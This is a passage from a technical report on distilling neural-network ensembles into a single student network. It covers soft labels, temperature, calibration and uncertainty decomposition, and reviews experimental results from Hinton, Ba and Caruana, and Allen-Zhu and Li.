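# Distilling an ensemble into a single network, and what is lost

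## What an ensemble provides and what a student could keep

Ensemble distillation trains one neural network to reproduce the predictions of several others, which are the members of an ensemble. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any one of its members and gives a better indication of when it may be wrong, but every new input has to pass through every member. The distilled network needs only one pass. It can closely match the ensemble's accuracy and still lose most of the information about where the members disagreed.

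### Training and averaging the members

Most networks in this field are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and computes one number, called a logit, for each class. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training starts from random weights (the network's adjustable numbers), goes through the training examples in random order, and changes the weights a little at each step to raise the probability of the correct class. The random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.

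Training the same network on the same data with a different random seed produces different weights, because the training loss has many separate low points and the seed affects which one a run reaches. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that networks from such runs can differ significantly in their predictions for single inputs.

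Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained M networks independently, each on the whole training set, and relied on random starting weights and random data order to make them differ. They also tried an older method, giving each member its own random resample of the data, but this made performance worse, plausibly because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They recommended five members by default, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describe five as common, with diminishing returns beyond it.

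To combine the members, one averages their probabilities for each class c, given the input x:

p̄(c | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(c | x)

Suppose three members give a photograph the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox. The average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the ensemble predicts cat, although the third member gave dog the highest probability. If that member was wrong, averaging corrected its mistake. If all three had made the same mistake, averaging would not have corrected it, so the members need to differ.

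An ensemble of M networks needs M forward passes for each prediction (a forward pass is one run of an input through a network) and M sets of weights in memory. Running five members in parallel on five machines removes the extra delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that heavy computation is tolerable during training but much less so afterwards, when many users are waiting for answers. Distillation reduces computation only after training, since all the members must still be trained, and then the student as well.

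### Teacher, student, soft label, transfer set

The ensemble is the teacher and the single network is the student. The student may be smaller than the ensemble's members, but it often has the same architecture. For example, *Multi-source Transfer Learning with Convolutional Neural Networks for Lung Pattern Analysis* (2016) used a large ensemble as the teacher and one freshly initialised network with the original architecture as the student.

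An ordinary training label puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all the others. Here the teacher instead supplies a soft label, which is a full probability distribution over the classes. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. An ordinary label gives both classes zero. The soft label therefore contains some of what the teacher has learned about which classes resemble each other, as well as how uncertain its prediction was for this particular picture.

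The transfer set is the collection of inputs used to train the student on the teacher's outputs. It can be the original training set or a set of unlabelled inputs, since the teacher provides the labels. One runs every input through all M members, stores the outputs, and trains the student on them. After that, the members are no longer needed.

The choice of what to store is important. Mean distillation (often written EnD) trains the student on the average p̄ alone. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) introduced distribution distillation (EnD²), which trains the student on the M separate predictions and requires it to reproduce their spread as well as their average.

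### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration

Take a test set of n inputs xᵢ with correct classes yᵢ, and let ŷᵢ be the class to which the model gives the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions:

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

The bracket equals one when the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise. A correct answer at probability 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99.

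Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does take the probabilities into account:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A lower NLL is better. An example adds 0.01 to the sum before averaging if the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.99, 0.51 if it gave 0.6, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the lowest expected score. NLL can also worsen while accuracy improves, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed on test data for a network late in training.

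The NLL of the average prediction is never higher than the average of the members' NLLs, because the logarithm is concave. If two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their NLLs are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.204, whereas the averaged probability of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.693. Averaging is not guaranteed to improve accuracy in the same way, although in practice it usually does.

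A model is calibrated when its confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class, agrees with how often it is right. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of the mismatch. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin k, and weights the gaps by the number of predictions nₖ in the bin:

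ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Suppose 60 predictions out of 100 fall in a high bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 40 fall in a low bin with average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.70. Both gaps are 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.83 and the accuracy is 0.82, so the ECE drops to 0.01 even though the model is the same. Overconfidence in the high bin has cancelled underconfidence in the low bin. Both Gillis and Trappenberg and *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) point out this dependence on binning, which is a well-known weakness of the measure.

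A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. On a task with two equally common classes, a model that predicts the first class with probability 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated. It makes sense to report ECE with accuracy or NLL.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on cats and dogs still produces probabilities for cat and dog when given a photograph of a bird. Such an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. OOD detection uses an uncertainty score U(x) to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses a simple score, the highest class probability, and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

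To turn the score into a detector, one needs a threshold, and different thresholds trade missed detections against false alarms. AUROC avoids choosing one. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, as *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) defines it. Hendrycks and Gimpel give an equivalent reading that is easier to work with, the probability that a random input from one group scores higher than a random input from the other. Counting ties as half, this is:

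AUROC = P(U(unfamiliar) > U(familiar)) + ½ · P(U(unfamiliar) = U(familiar))

An AUROC of 50% is chance level and 100% is perfect separation. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.9, the unfamiliar input has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so a student whose scores are all twice the teacher's has the same AUROC even though its uncertainty values are badly off. It also depends on the two datasets being compared. A detector that separates animal photographs from random noise may do much worse when the unfamiliar inputs are animals of a new species.

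### Splitting the uncertainty

Any score computed from the average prediction alone does not separate two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty, often called aleatoric, arises when the input itself is ambiguous, like a blurred photograph that could show either of two animals. The model may also lack knowledge about the kind of input it is given, which is called knowledge or epistemic uncertainty. More training data can in principle reduce knowledge uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

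An ensemble offers a way of estimating the two separately, using entropy. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applied the split to networks with uncertain weights, and for an ensemble of M members it reads:

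total uncertainty = H(p̄)

data uncertainty = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

knowledge uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Knowledge uncertainty is thus the total uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of the individual members. This difference is a mutual information, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. For an ensemble, it is the expected reduction from learning which member is the true model, if each is equally likely to be. It is zero when all members make the same prediction, and it cannot exceed ln M for M members, which is 1.609 nats for five.

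Two small ensembles make the difference concrete. Each has two members and faces one input with two possible classes.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Member 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.01, 0.99) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Total uncertainty | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Data uncertainty | 0.693 nats | 0.056 nats |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 0 nats | 0.637 nats |

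The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so the total uncertainty is −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Each member of ensemble A has this same entropy, and subtracting it from the total leaves zero. Each member of ensemble B has entropy −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056, which leaves 0.693 − 0.056 ≈ 0.637. The remainder is larger for B because its members assign probability 0.99 to opposite classes, while A's members all give the two classes equal probability.

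In mean distillation, the student's target is (0.5, 0.5) for both A and B. A student that learns this target perfectly has exactly the right total uncertainty, but no later calculation on its output can recover the split between data and knowledge uncertainty, because the same output would have to yield a knowledge uncertainty of 0 for A and 0.637 for B. Formally, the student is an ensemble with M = 1, so its total and data uncertainty are equal and its knowledge uncertainty is zero for every input, familiar or not. Malinin and colleagues make this loss the motivation for distribution distillation.

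How much it helps to separate knowledge uncertainty from total uncertainty depends on the data. If all familiar inputs look like A and all unfamiliar ones look like B, every input has the same total uncertainty, so ranking by it gives an AUROC of 50%, while ranking by knowledge uncertainty gives 100%. If the familiar inputs are mostly clear-cut instead, their total uncertainty is already low, and a student that learns only the ensemble's average prediction can do about as well.

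Accuracy, NLL, ECE and any OOD score built on total uncertainty depend on the ensemble's predictions only through their average, so a student that matched this average exactly on every test input would score the same as the ensemble. If a student trained on the average does worse than its teacher on one of these measures, it has failed to match the average on at least one input. Even a perfect match would lose the split of total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

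Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the split but doubt that its quantities mean what their names suggest. Complete ignorance about a two-class problem can be represented by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The formula then gives a knowledge uncertainty of only 0.193 nats, much less than the 0.637 of ensemble B, whose members each make a confident prediction. The measure tracks disagreement, which isn't quite the same as ignorance. If every member of an ensemble assigns the bird a 0.99 probability of being a cat, the knowledge uncertainty is zero. The estimate is also coarse with only five or ten members. The quantity can still be a useful score for OOD detection, but a student that reproduces it faithfully will reproduce these faults too.

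### The retained fraction

Papers on distillation use different datasets and networks, so raw accuracies are hard to compare between them. The retained fraction puts the student on a scale between an ordinary network and the ensemble:

retained fraction = (student − single model) / (ensemble − single model)

The single model should have the same architecture as the student and be trained in the ordinary way on the correct labels. If the ensemble's members also have that architecture, they can serve as the single models, and their mean score is a better baseline than any one member's. Hinton and colleagues reported one of their speech recognition results as the share of the ensemble's improvement that the student kept.

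In a made-up example, the single model has an accuracy of 80%, the ensemble 84% and the student 83%. The student gains 3 of a possible 4 points, so the retained fraction is 0.75. The same formula works for measures where lower is better, because both differences change sign. If the ECE is 6% for the single model, 2% for the ensemble and 5% for the student, the retained fraction is (5 − 6)/(2 − 6) = 0.25. This student would have kept three quarters of the gain in accuracy and a quarter of the gain in calibration. A value below zero means that the student is worse than the single model, and a value above one means that it is better than the ensemble.

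The retained fraction becomes unstable when the ensemble's gain over the single model is small. Suppose the single model reaches 95.0%, the ensemble 95.2% and the student 95.1%, so the retained fraction is 0.5. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.1 points is ten images. If another training run of the same student gets ten more images right, the fraction rises to 1, and if it gets ten fewer right, the fraction falls to 0. In the earlier case, with a gain of 4 points, the same change would have moved the fraction by only 0.025. When the ensemble is no better than the single model, the fraction has no sensible meaning.

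Measuring the share of an ensemble's gain that a student keeps is most likely to cause problems for calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of networks are already well calibrated on their own, which leaves an ensemble less to improve. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite work in which the apparent advantage of ensembles narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. A student can therefore appear to keep most of a large calibration gain that could have been achieved without an ensemble, by simply rescaling the single model's confidence. Correcting the single model first may leave an ensemble gain too small to divide by.

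## Training the student on the ensemble's average prediction

Mean distillation is ordinary training with a different target. After storing the members' average p̄(c | x) for every input x in the transfer set, one adjusts the student's weights until its own probabilities q(c | x) are close to it. The usual measure of closeness is the cross-entropy:

L(x) = −Σ_c p̄(c | x) ln q(c | x)

If p̄ put probability 1 on the correct class, this loss would be the example's ordinary negative log-likelihood, so existing training code needs little change.

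The three members in the earlier photograph example had the average (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox. A student that outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a cross-entropy of 1.052 on this photograph. A student that outputs the average exactly has 0.943, which is the lowest possible value and equals the entropy of the average. The difference of 0.109 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the average to the student:

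KL(p̄ ‖ q) = Σ_c p̄(c) ln [p̄(c) / q(c)] = L − H(p̄)

Some papers use the cross-entropy as the loss and others use the KL divergence. The two differ only by H(p̄), the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which doesn't depend on the student's weights. Both losses therefore have the same gradient, and the choice makes no difference to training.

The cross-entropy is also linear in its target:

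−Σ_c p̄(c) ln q(c) = (1/M) Σₘ [−Σ_c pₘ(c) ln q(c)]

Training the student on one member's prediction at a time, picked at random, would therefore give the same gradient on average. So even if the student is trained on every member's prediction separately, with this loss it still learns only their average.

When the correct labels are known, adding a second loss term for them usually helps. Hinton and colleagues got their best results from a weighted average of the two cross-entropies, generally with a considerably lower weight on the correct labels. They explain that a small student can't match the soft labels exactly, and that erring towards the correct answer helps. But the extra term also changes the ideal output. With a weight of 0.1 on the label "cat", the ideal output for the photograph moves from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.55, 0.36, 0.09), so even a perfect student would no longer reproduce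 the ensemble's prediction.

### Temperature

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a confident teacher gives nearly all the probability to the correct digit. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the network gives one 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. These ratios carry information about what each digit looks like, but the probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect the cross-entropy.

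The remedy is to divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. For a teacher with logits vᵢ:

pᵢ(T) = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 10, the first 2 in the example gets a soft label in which the 3 has about a quarter of the probability of the 2, and the 7 about an eighth. The student trains at the same temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards. With a weight w on the correct class y, the full loss is:

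L = (1 − w) · T² · [−Σᵢ pᵢ(T) ln qᵢ(T)] + w · [−ln q_y(1)]

The soft-label term is multiplied by T² because its gradient shrinks roughly as 1/T². Without this factor, raising the temperature from 2 to 10 would make the gradient about 25 times smaller, and the correct labels would dominate training. The factor keeps the two terms in balance, so w does not have to be reset for each new temperature.

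### The high-temperature limit

At high temperature, the soft-label loss turns into a squared error between logits. Hinton and colleagues derive this from the gradient. Call the student's logits zᵢ and let there be N classes. Without the factor T², the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to one of the student's logits is:

∂L/∂zᵢ = (1/T) · [qᵢ(T) − pᵢ(T)]

If T is large compared with the logits, zᵢ/T is small and exp(zᵢ/T) ≈ 1 + zᵢ/T. The same holds for the teacher, so:

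∂L/∂zᵢ ≈ (1/T) · [(1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T) − (1 + vᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ vⱼ/T)]

Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change a softmax, so one can shift both sets to sum to zero. Both denominators then equal N, the ones cancel, and what remains is:

∂L/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

Multiplying the gradient by T² cancels its 1/T² factor and leaves (zᵢ − vᵢ)/N, which is the gradient of the squared error (1/2N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − vᵢ)².

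The student can also be trained to minimise squared error on the logits, without any temperature. Ba and Caruana argued for this in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014). Logits of (10, 20, 30) give probabilities of about (2×10⁻⁹, 4×10⁻⁵, 0.9999), so a student trained on the probabilities learns almost nothing about the first two classes, whereas squared error on the logits weights all three equally. In their experiments, training on the logits worked better than using the KL divergence or squared error on probabilities.

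They also pointed out that logits of (−10, 0, 10) give the same probabilities as (10, 20, 30), and took this as a further reason to copy logits, since the teacher represents the two cases differently. This argument seems weaker, because the shift of 20 doesn't change any prediction or the high-temperature loss.

It isn't obvious that every logit deserves equal weight either. Hinton and colleagues note that the teacher's training hardly constrains its very negative logits, so these may be mostly noise. A moderate temperature gives them less weight. On MNIST, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. Copying every logit may waste a very small student's capacity without harming a much larger student.

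Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested both losses with the same teacher and student on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The student reached 66.2% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.5% with logit matching and 71.0% with cross-entropy at a temperature of 5 plus a small label term. The learning rates also differed, so the half-point difference between the two losses is weak evidence about which is better.

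### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

A single teacher has one set of logits, but an ensemble has M, and there are two natural ways to combine them. One can average the members' probabilities, as the definition of p̄ does, or average their logits and apply the softmax afterwards. Averaging logits gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to one:

g(c) = (1/Z) · Πₘ pₘ(c)^(1/M), where Z makes the total equal to 1

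The two can disagree even about the predicted class, as with these two members:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Member 2 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.455 | 0.190 | 0.355 |
| Average of logits, then softmax | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.246 |

For cat, the geometric mean before rescaling is √(0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095, and for dog it is √(0.09 × 0.29) ≈ 0.162. Averaging probabilities predicts cat, because one member gives it a probability of 0.90. Averaging logits predicts dog, the only class to which both members give a probability above 0.01. Under the geometric mean, a near-zero probability from a single member can almost eliminate a class. When the members roughly agree, the two averages are close.

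The average of the probabilities is the distribution q that minimises Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ q), and the rescaled geometric mean is the one that minimises Σₘ KL(q ‖ pₘ). Hinton and colleagues allow either as the target and don't report which did better. Their lecture slides, *Dark knowledge* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean), divide the averaged logits by the temperature. Ba and Caruana also averaged logits.

The uncertainty measures in this report are all defined for p̄, which is a good reason to average probabilities if those measures matter. The split into data and knowledge uncertainty doesn't work with the geometric mean. For two members with predictions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01), the geometric mean's entropy is about 0.31 nats, less than the members' average entropy of 0.37, so the "knowledge uncertainty" would be negative.

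Temperature affects which mean the student learns. If one softens each member's prediction at a high temperature T and then averages the probabilities, the student's logits approach the average of the members' logits, because the derivation above applies to each member separately. At T = 1, the student predicts approximately the geometric mean, although the procedure averaged only probabilities. In the table's example at T = 10, a student that matches the softened average perfectly outputs (0.323, 0.417, 0.260) at T = 1, so it predicts dog. Reproducing p̄ requires averaging at T = 1 first and then softening the result, using ln p̄(c) as the teacher's logits.

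### Compressing ensembles with synthetic inputs

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published the basic method in *Model Compression* (2006), nine years before Hinton and colleagues named it distillation. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists other names for closely related work, including "mimicking models" and "compact approximations".

The 2006 paper trained one neural network of modest size to copy a much larger ensemble. Finding enough inputs was difficult because all the labelled data had already been used to train the ensemble. The researchers generated new inputs with a procedure they called MUNGE, which works on tables with one row per example and one column per feature. It finds a row's nearest neighbour in the training data. Then, with a fixed probability for each feature, it replaces the row's value with a random draw from around the neighbour's value. The main settings in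 the code from *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a later personal blog post, are the probability of a replacement, a parameter for the spread of the random draw, and the number of synthetic rows per original row.

For instance, a three-room flat of 80 square metres might have a four-room neighbour of 95 square metres. MUNGE could change the first flat's area to 94 square metres, producing a new but plausible example. Drawing each feature independently from the whole table could produce a one-room flat of 400 square metres. *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (2020) describes the procedure as a few steps of Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution by redrawing one feature at a time given the others.

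The ensemble labelled the synthetic rows, and the small network trained on them. According to Ba and Caruana, the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Caruana was one of the original researchers, and "often" does not specify how far the small networks fell short on the other tasks.

Liu and colleagues explain why made-up inputs help in distillation when they can easily hurt ordinary training. Nobody knows the correct label of an invented example, but the student's task in distillation is to copy the teacher, so the teacher's output is the correct target by definition. They replaced MUNGE with a generative adversarial network, a network trained to produce realistic examples, and tested it on random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. Small student forests reduced computation and storage by factors of 25 to 336 and lost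 less than 1.2% in test performance. The same synthetic data made students worse when they trained on the original task instead of copying a teacher. The section on why students fail to match their ensembles discusses which inputs suit modern image networks.

Ba and Caruana applied the 2006 method to deep networks. They averaged the logits of nine convolutional networks trained on recorded speech and trained a network with a single, very wide, nonlinear layer on the result. Its phone error rate (errors in recognising individual speech sounds) was 20.0%, compared with 23.6% for a similar wide network trained on the correct labels and 18.5% for the ensemble. The retained fraction was therefore 0.71. But one convolutional network alone reached 19.5%, so most of the ensemble's advantage over the label-trained network came from the teachers' better architecture rather than averaging.

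Their CIFAR-10 experiment isolates the ensemble's contribution better because only the teacher changed. The student's error was 15.1% when the teacher was a single convolutional network with 12.0% error, and 14.2% when the teacher was an ensemble of four with 11.0% error. Ensembling therefore reduced the teacher's error by 1.0 point and the student's by 0.9, although the student's error remained about three points higher than its teacher's in both cases.

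### Ten speech models in one

The best-known early result for an ensemble of neural networks is the speech experiment by Hinton and colleagues. Their baseline was a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model in Android's voice search, with eight hidden layers and about 85 million parameters. It classified each short frame of sound into one of 14,000 speech states. They trained it on about 2,000 hours of spoken English, which gave about 700 million training examples.

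They then trained ten models with the same architecture and data, differing only in their starting weights, and distilled them into a single model the same size as each of the ten. They tried temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and gave the correct labels a relative weight of 0.5. Frame accuracy is the share of frames the model classifies correctly. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the final transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

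| | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (baseline) | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled student | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The student kept 1.9 points of the ensemble's 2.2-point gain in frame accuracy, a fraction of 0.86. For word error rate the fraction is nominally 1, but the ensemble's gain was only 0.2 points, and because the error rates are rounded to one decimal, the true fraction could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. Frame accuracy is therefore much better evidence that distillation worked. Hinton and colleagues attribute the small gain in word error rate to a mismatch between the training objective, which is to classify frames, and the final goal of getting words right.

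Two other experiments in the paper used a single teacher, so they are more about soft labels in general than about ensembles. In one, a speech model trained with ordinary labels on only 3% of the data peaked at 44.5% frame accuracy and then got worse. Training on the same 3% with soft labels from a model trained on all the data raised accuracy to 57.0%.

The second experiment removed every 3 from the MNIST transfer set. The student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. When the researchers increased a single parameter, the student's bias towards answering "3", it misclassified only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" in the soft labels of other digits. The researchers chose the size of the increase using the test set, so the figure of 14 is somewhat optimistic.

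### Distilling samples from a Bayesian posterior

An ensemble's members can be samples from a Bayesian posterior instead of separately trained networks. In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior distribution over a network's weights and updates it on the training data. The resulting posterior gives high probability to weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice, one draws a finite sample of settings from the posterior and averages their predictions.

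In *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015) drew their samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step of ordinary gradient training so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings. They trained the student at the same time. After each noisy step, the student took one step towards the current setting's predictions. The algorithm could then discard that setting, so it never had to store the ensemble. This works because the cross-entropy is linear in its target.

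On MNIST, a network with ordinary training had a test error of 1.536%. Averaging about 10,000 sampled networks reduced this to 1.271%, and the student, with the same architecture as one sample, reached 1.307%. The student therefore retained 0.86 of the ensemble's improvement, the same fraction as for Hinton's frame accuracy, which is probably a coincidence. It was noticeably worse than the ensemble at assigning probabilities. The negative log-likelihood was 0.0613 for the ordinary network, 0.0419 for the ensemble and 0.0502 for the student, so the student retained only 0.57 of the improvement on this measure.

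One possible reason for such a gap is that the student is too small. The average of many simple functions can be more complicated than any of them, so a student may need to be larger than a member to copy it. A smaller experiment by Korattikara and colleagues, with two classes of points in a plane, suggests this. They measured the KL divergence from a very accurate reference posterior, which was 0.007 for the ensemble and 0.246 for an ordinary network. It was 0.031 for a student with the same architecture as the members, 0.014 for one with ten times as many hidden units, and 0.009 for one with a second hidden layer.

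The method also works for regression, where the network predicts a number. The student then outputs a mean and a variance. If two members predict 2 and 4 and each assumes a noise variance of 1, the best student output is a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, of which 1 is noise and 1 is disagreement. Since all the members here share one fixed noise variance, subtracting it from the student's variance recovers the disagreement. This is impossible for a classifier trained on p̄, and would also be impossible for the regression student if the noise varied from input to input.

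### What distillation costs

Distillation adds M forward passes over the transfer set and the student's own training to the M training runs that the ensemble needs anyway. The savings at inference, when the finished model makes predictions, have to make up for this extra computation. Storing full soft labels for the speech data above would also mean keeping almost 10 trillion numbers, unless they are recomputed during training.

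Distillation saves computation overall only if the student makes enough predictions. Suppose the ensemble has five members, the student has their architecture, and it trains for 30 passes over a million inputs. If each training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes per input, training the student takes the equivalent of 90 million forward passes, and labelling the inputs with the ensemble takes another 5 million. Each later prediction saves four passes, so it takes about 24 million predictions to make up for this computation. A popular phone feature would reach that number quickly, while a model for a small scientific study might never reach it.

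For the Bayesian version, Korattikara and colleagues measured 1.3 milliseconds per training step for an ordinary network, 1.6 for the sampler alone and 3.2 for the sampler and student together. Training also needed twice the memory. Compared with keeping all the sampled networks, the student reduced storage and the computation needed for prediction by a factor of 10,000.

Distilling an ensemble requires training it first, which can take too long. Hinton and colleagues ran into this problem with an internal Google dataset of 100 million images. A single network had already trained on it for about six months using many processors, and a full ensemble would have taken years. They instead added 61 specialist networks, which took only a few days to train. Each started from the main network's weights and concentrated on a group of easily confused classes. Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.1%, but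 they had not yet shown that they could distil the specialists back into a single network.

A separate student is not always necessary. In an experiment from their slides, Hinton and colleagues trained ten small MNIST networks together, teaching each to match the group's current average as well as the correct labels. These networks averaged 126 test errors, compared with 158 for networks trained independently and 143 for the ensemble of those independent networks. So one of the jointly trained networks could replace the independent ensemble without a further training run, although all ten still had to be trained.

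## How much accuracy transfers, and why

The share of an ensemble's accuracy gain that a student keeps varies widely between image classifiers. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) distilled ensembles of six different networks. On the harder of their two datasets, the students kept between 40% and 84% of the gain. They also proposed an influential theory of why a student can learn from an ensemble what it fails to learn from the correct labels.

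Allen-Zhu and Li used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All six architectures were residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. ResNet-34 has 34 layers of a basic width, and ResNet-28-10 has 28 layers that are ten times as wide. For each architecture, they trained ten networks on the full training set with different random seeds and averaged their outputs. They then trained a student with the same architecture on the same images, using the weighted loss from Hinton and colleagues with a tuned temperature and label weight. The last column below is for self-distillation, where the teacher is a single network with the student's architecture.

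| CIFAR-100 accuracy | Single model | Ensemble of ten | Student | Retained fraction | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.74% | 0.40 | 73.14% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 79.23% | 0.50 | 79.07% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 79.03% | 0.56 | 78.12% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.81% | 0.72 | 83.56% |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17% | 84.33% | 83.71% | 0.80 | 83.26% |
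| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 82.67% | 0.84 | 82.25% |

The ResNet-34 student gained 2.08 of a possible 5.19 points (40%), and the ResNet-28-10 student gained 2.30 of 3.18 (72%). Each student figure in the table comes from one run. Allen-Zhu and Li also repeated every distillation ten times. Based on the average accuracies from those runs, students gained between 37% and 79% of the possible points, with ResNet-34 again the lowest and ResNet-28-10 the highest.

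On CIFAR-10 the fractions run from 0.57 to 1.04, but they are less reliable because the ensembles gained so little, at most 1.3 points and only 0.5 for ResNet-28-10.

The very wide networks kept much more of the gain on CIFAR-100 than the narrow ones. Perhaps a wide student has more capacity to represent what ten networks have learned. The table isn't enough to show this, because the teachers changed along with the students, and the wide ensembles also had a smaller gain to transfer.

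Size alone doesn't explain why the ensembles do well. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained the average of ten ResNet-34s jointly from the start, as one large network, it reached 68.88% accuracy on CIFAR-100, worse than a single ResNet-34. With the widest networks, they had enough memory for only four to six copies, and joint training improved on a single model by at most half a percentage point.

The student's higher accuracy is puzzling because every member already classified practically all its training images correctly, and the student had the same architecture and saw the same images. The ResNet-28-10 student reached 83.81%, so that architecture can represent a better classifier than the one produced by training on the correct labels. The soft labels must therefore have contained something useful that the correct labels did not.

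### Several features for each class

Allen-Zhu and Li's answer is the multi-view account. A network can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs of cars show all three, but one taken from directly in front may hide the wheels. A network that recognises cars only by their wheels gets most cars right but misses those whose wheels are hidden.

Their simplest example has two classes, with features v₁ and v₂ belonging to class 1 and v₃ and v₄ to class 2. In 80% of images, both features of the correct class are present at strength 1. In the other 20%, only one is. Every image also contains one feature of the wrong class at strength 0.1, as when a car's headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

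A network trained on the correct labels quickly learns one feature per class, and which one depends on its random starting weights. That is enough to correctly classify 90% of the training images, namely all those with both features and half of the rest. Once the network classifies an image correctly by a large margin, the image contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn another feature from them, so it memorises them by their noise. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new images.

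A network is equally likely to learn any of four combinations of features. To see what averaging does, we can treat a network's score for each class as the strength of the feature it has learned for that class. The table gives the scores (class 1, class 2) for two images of class 1.

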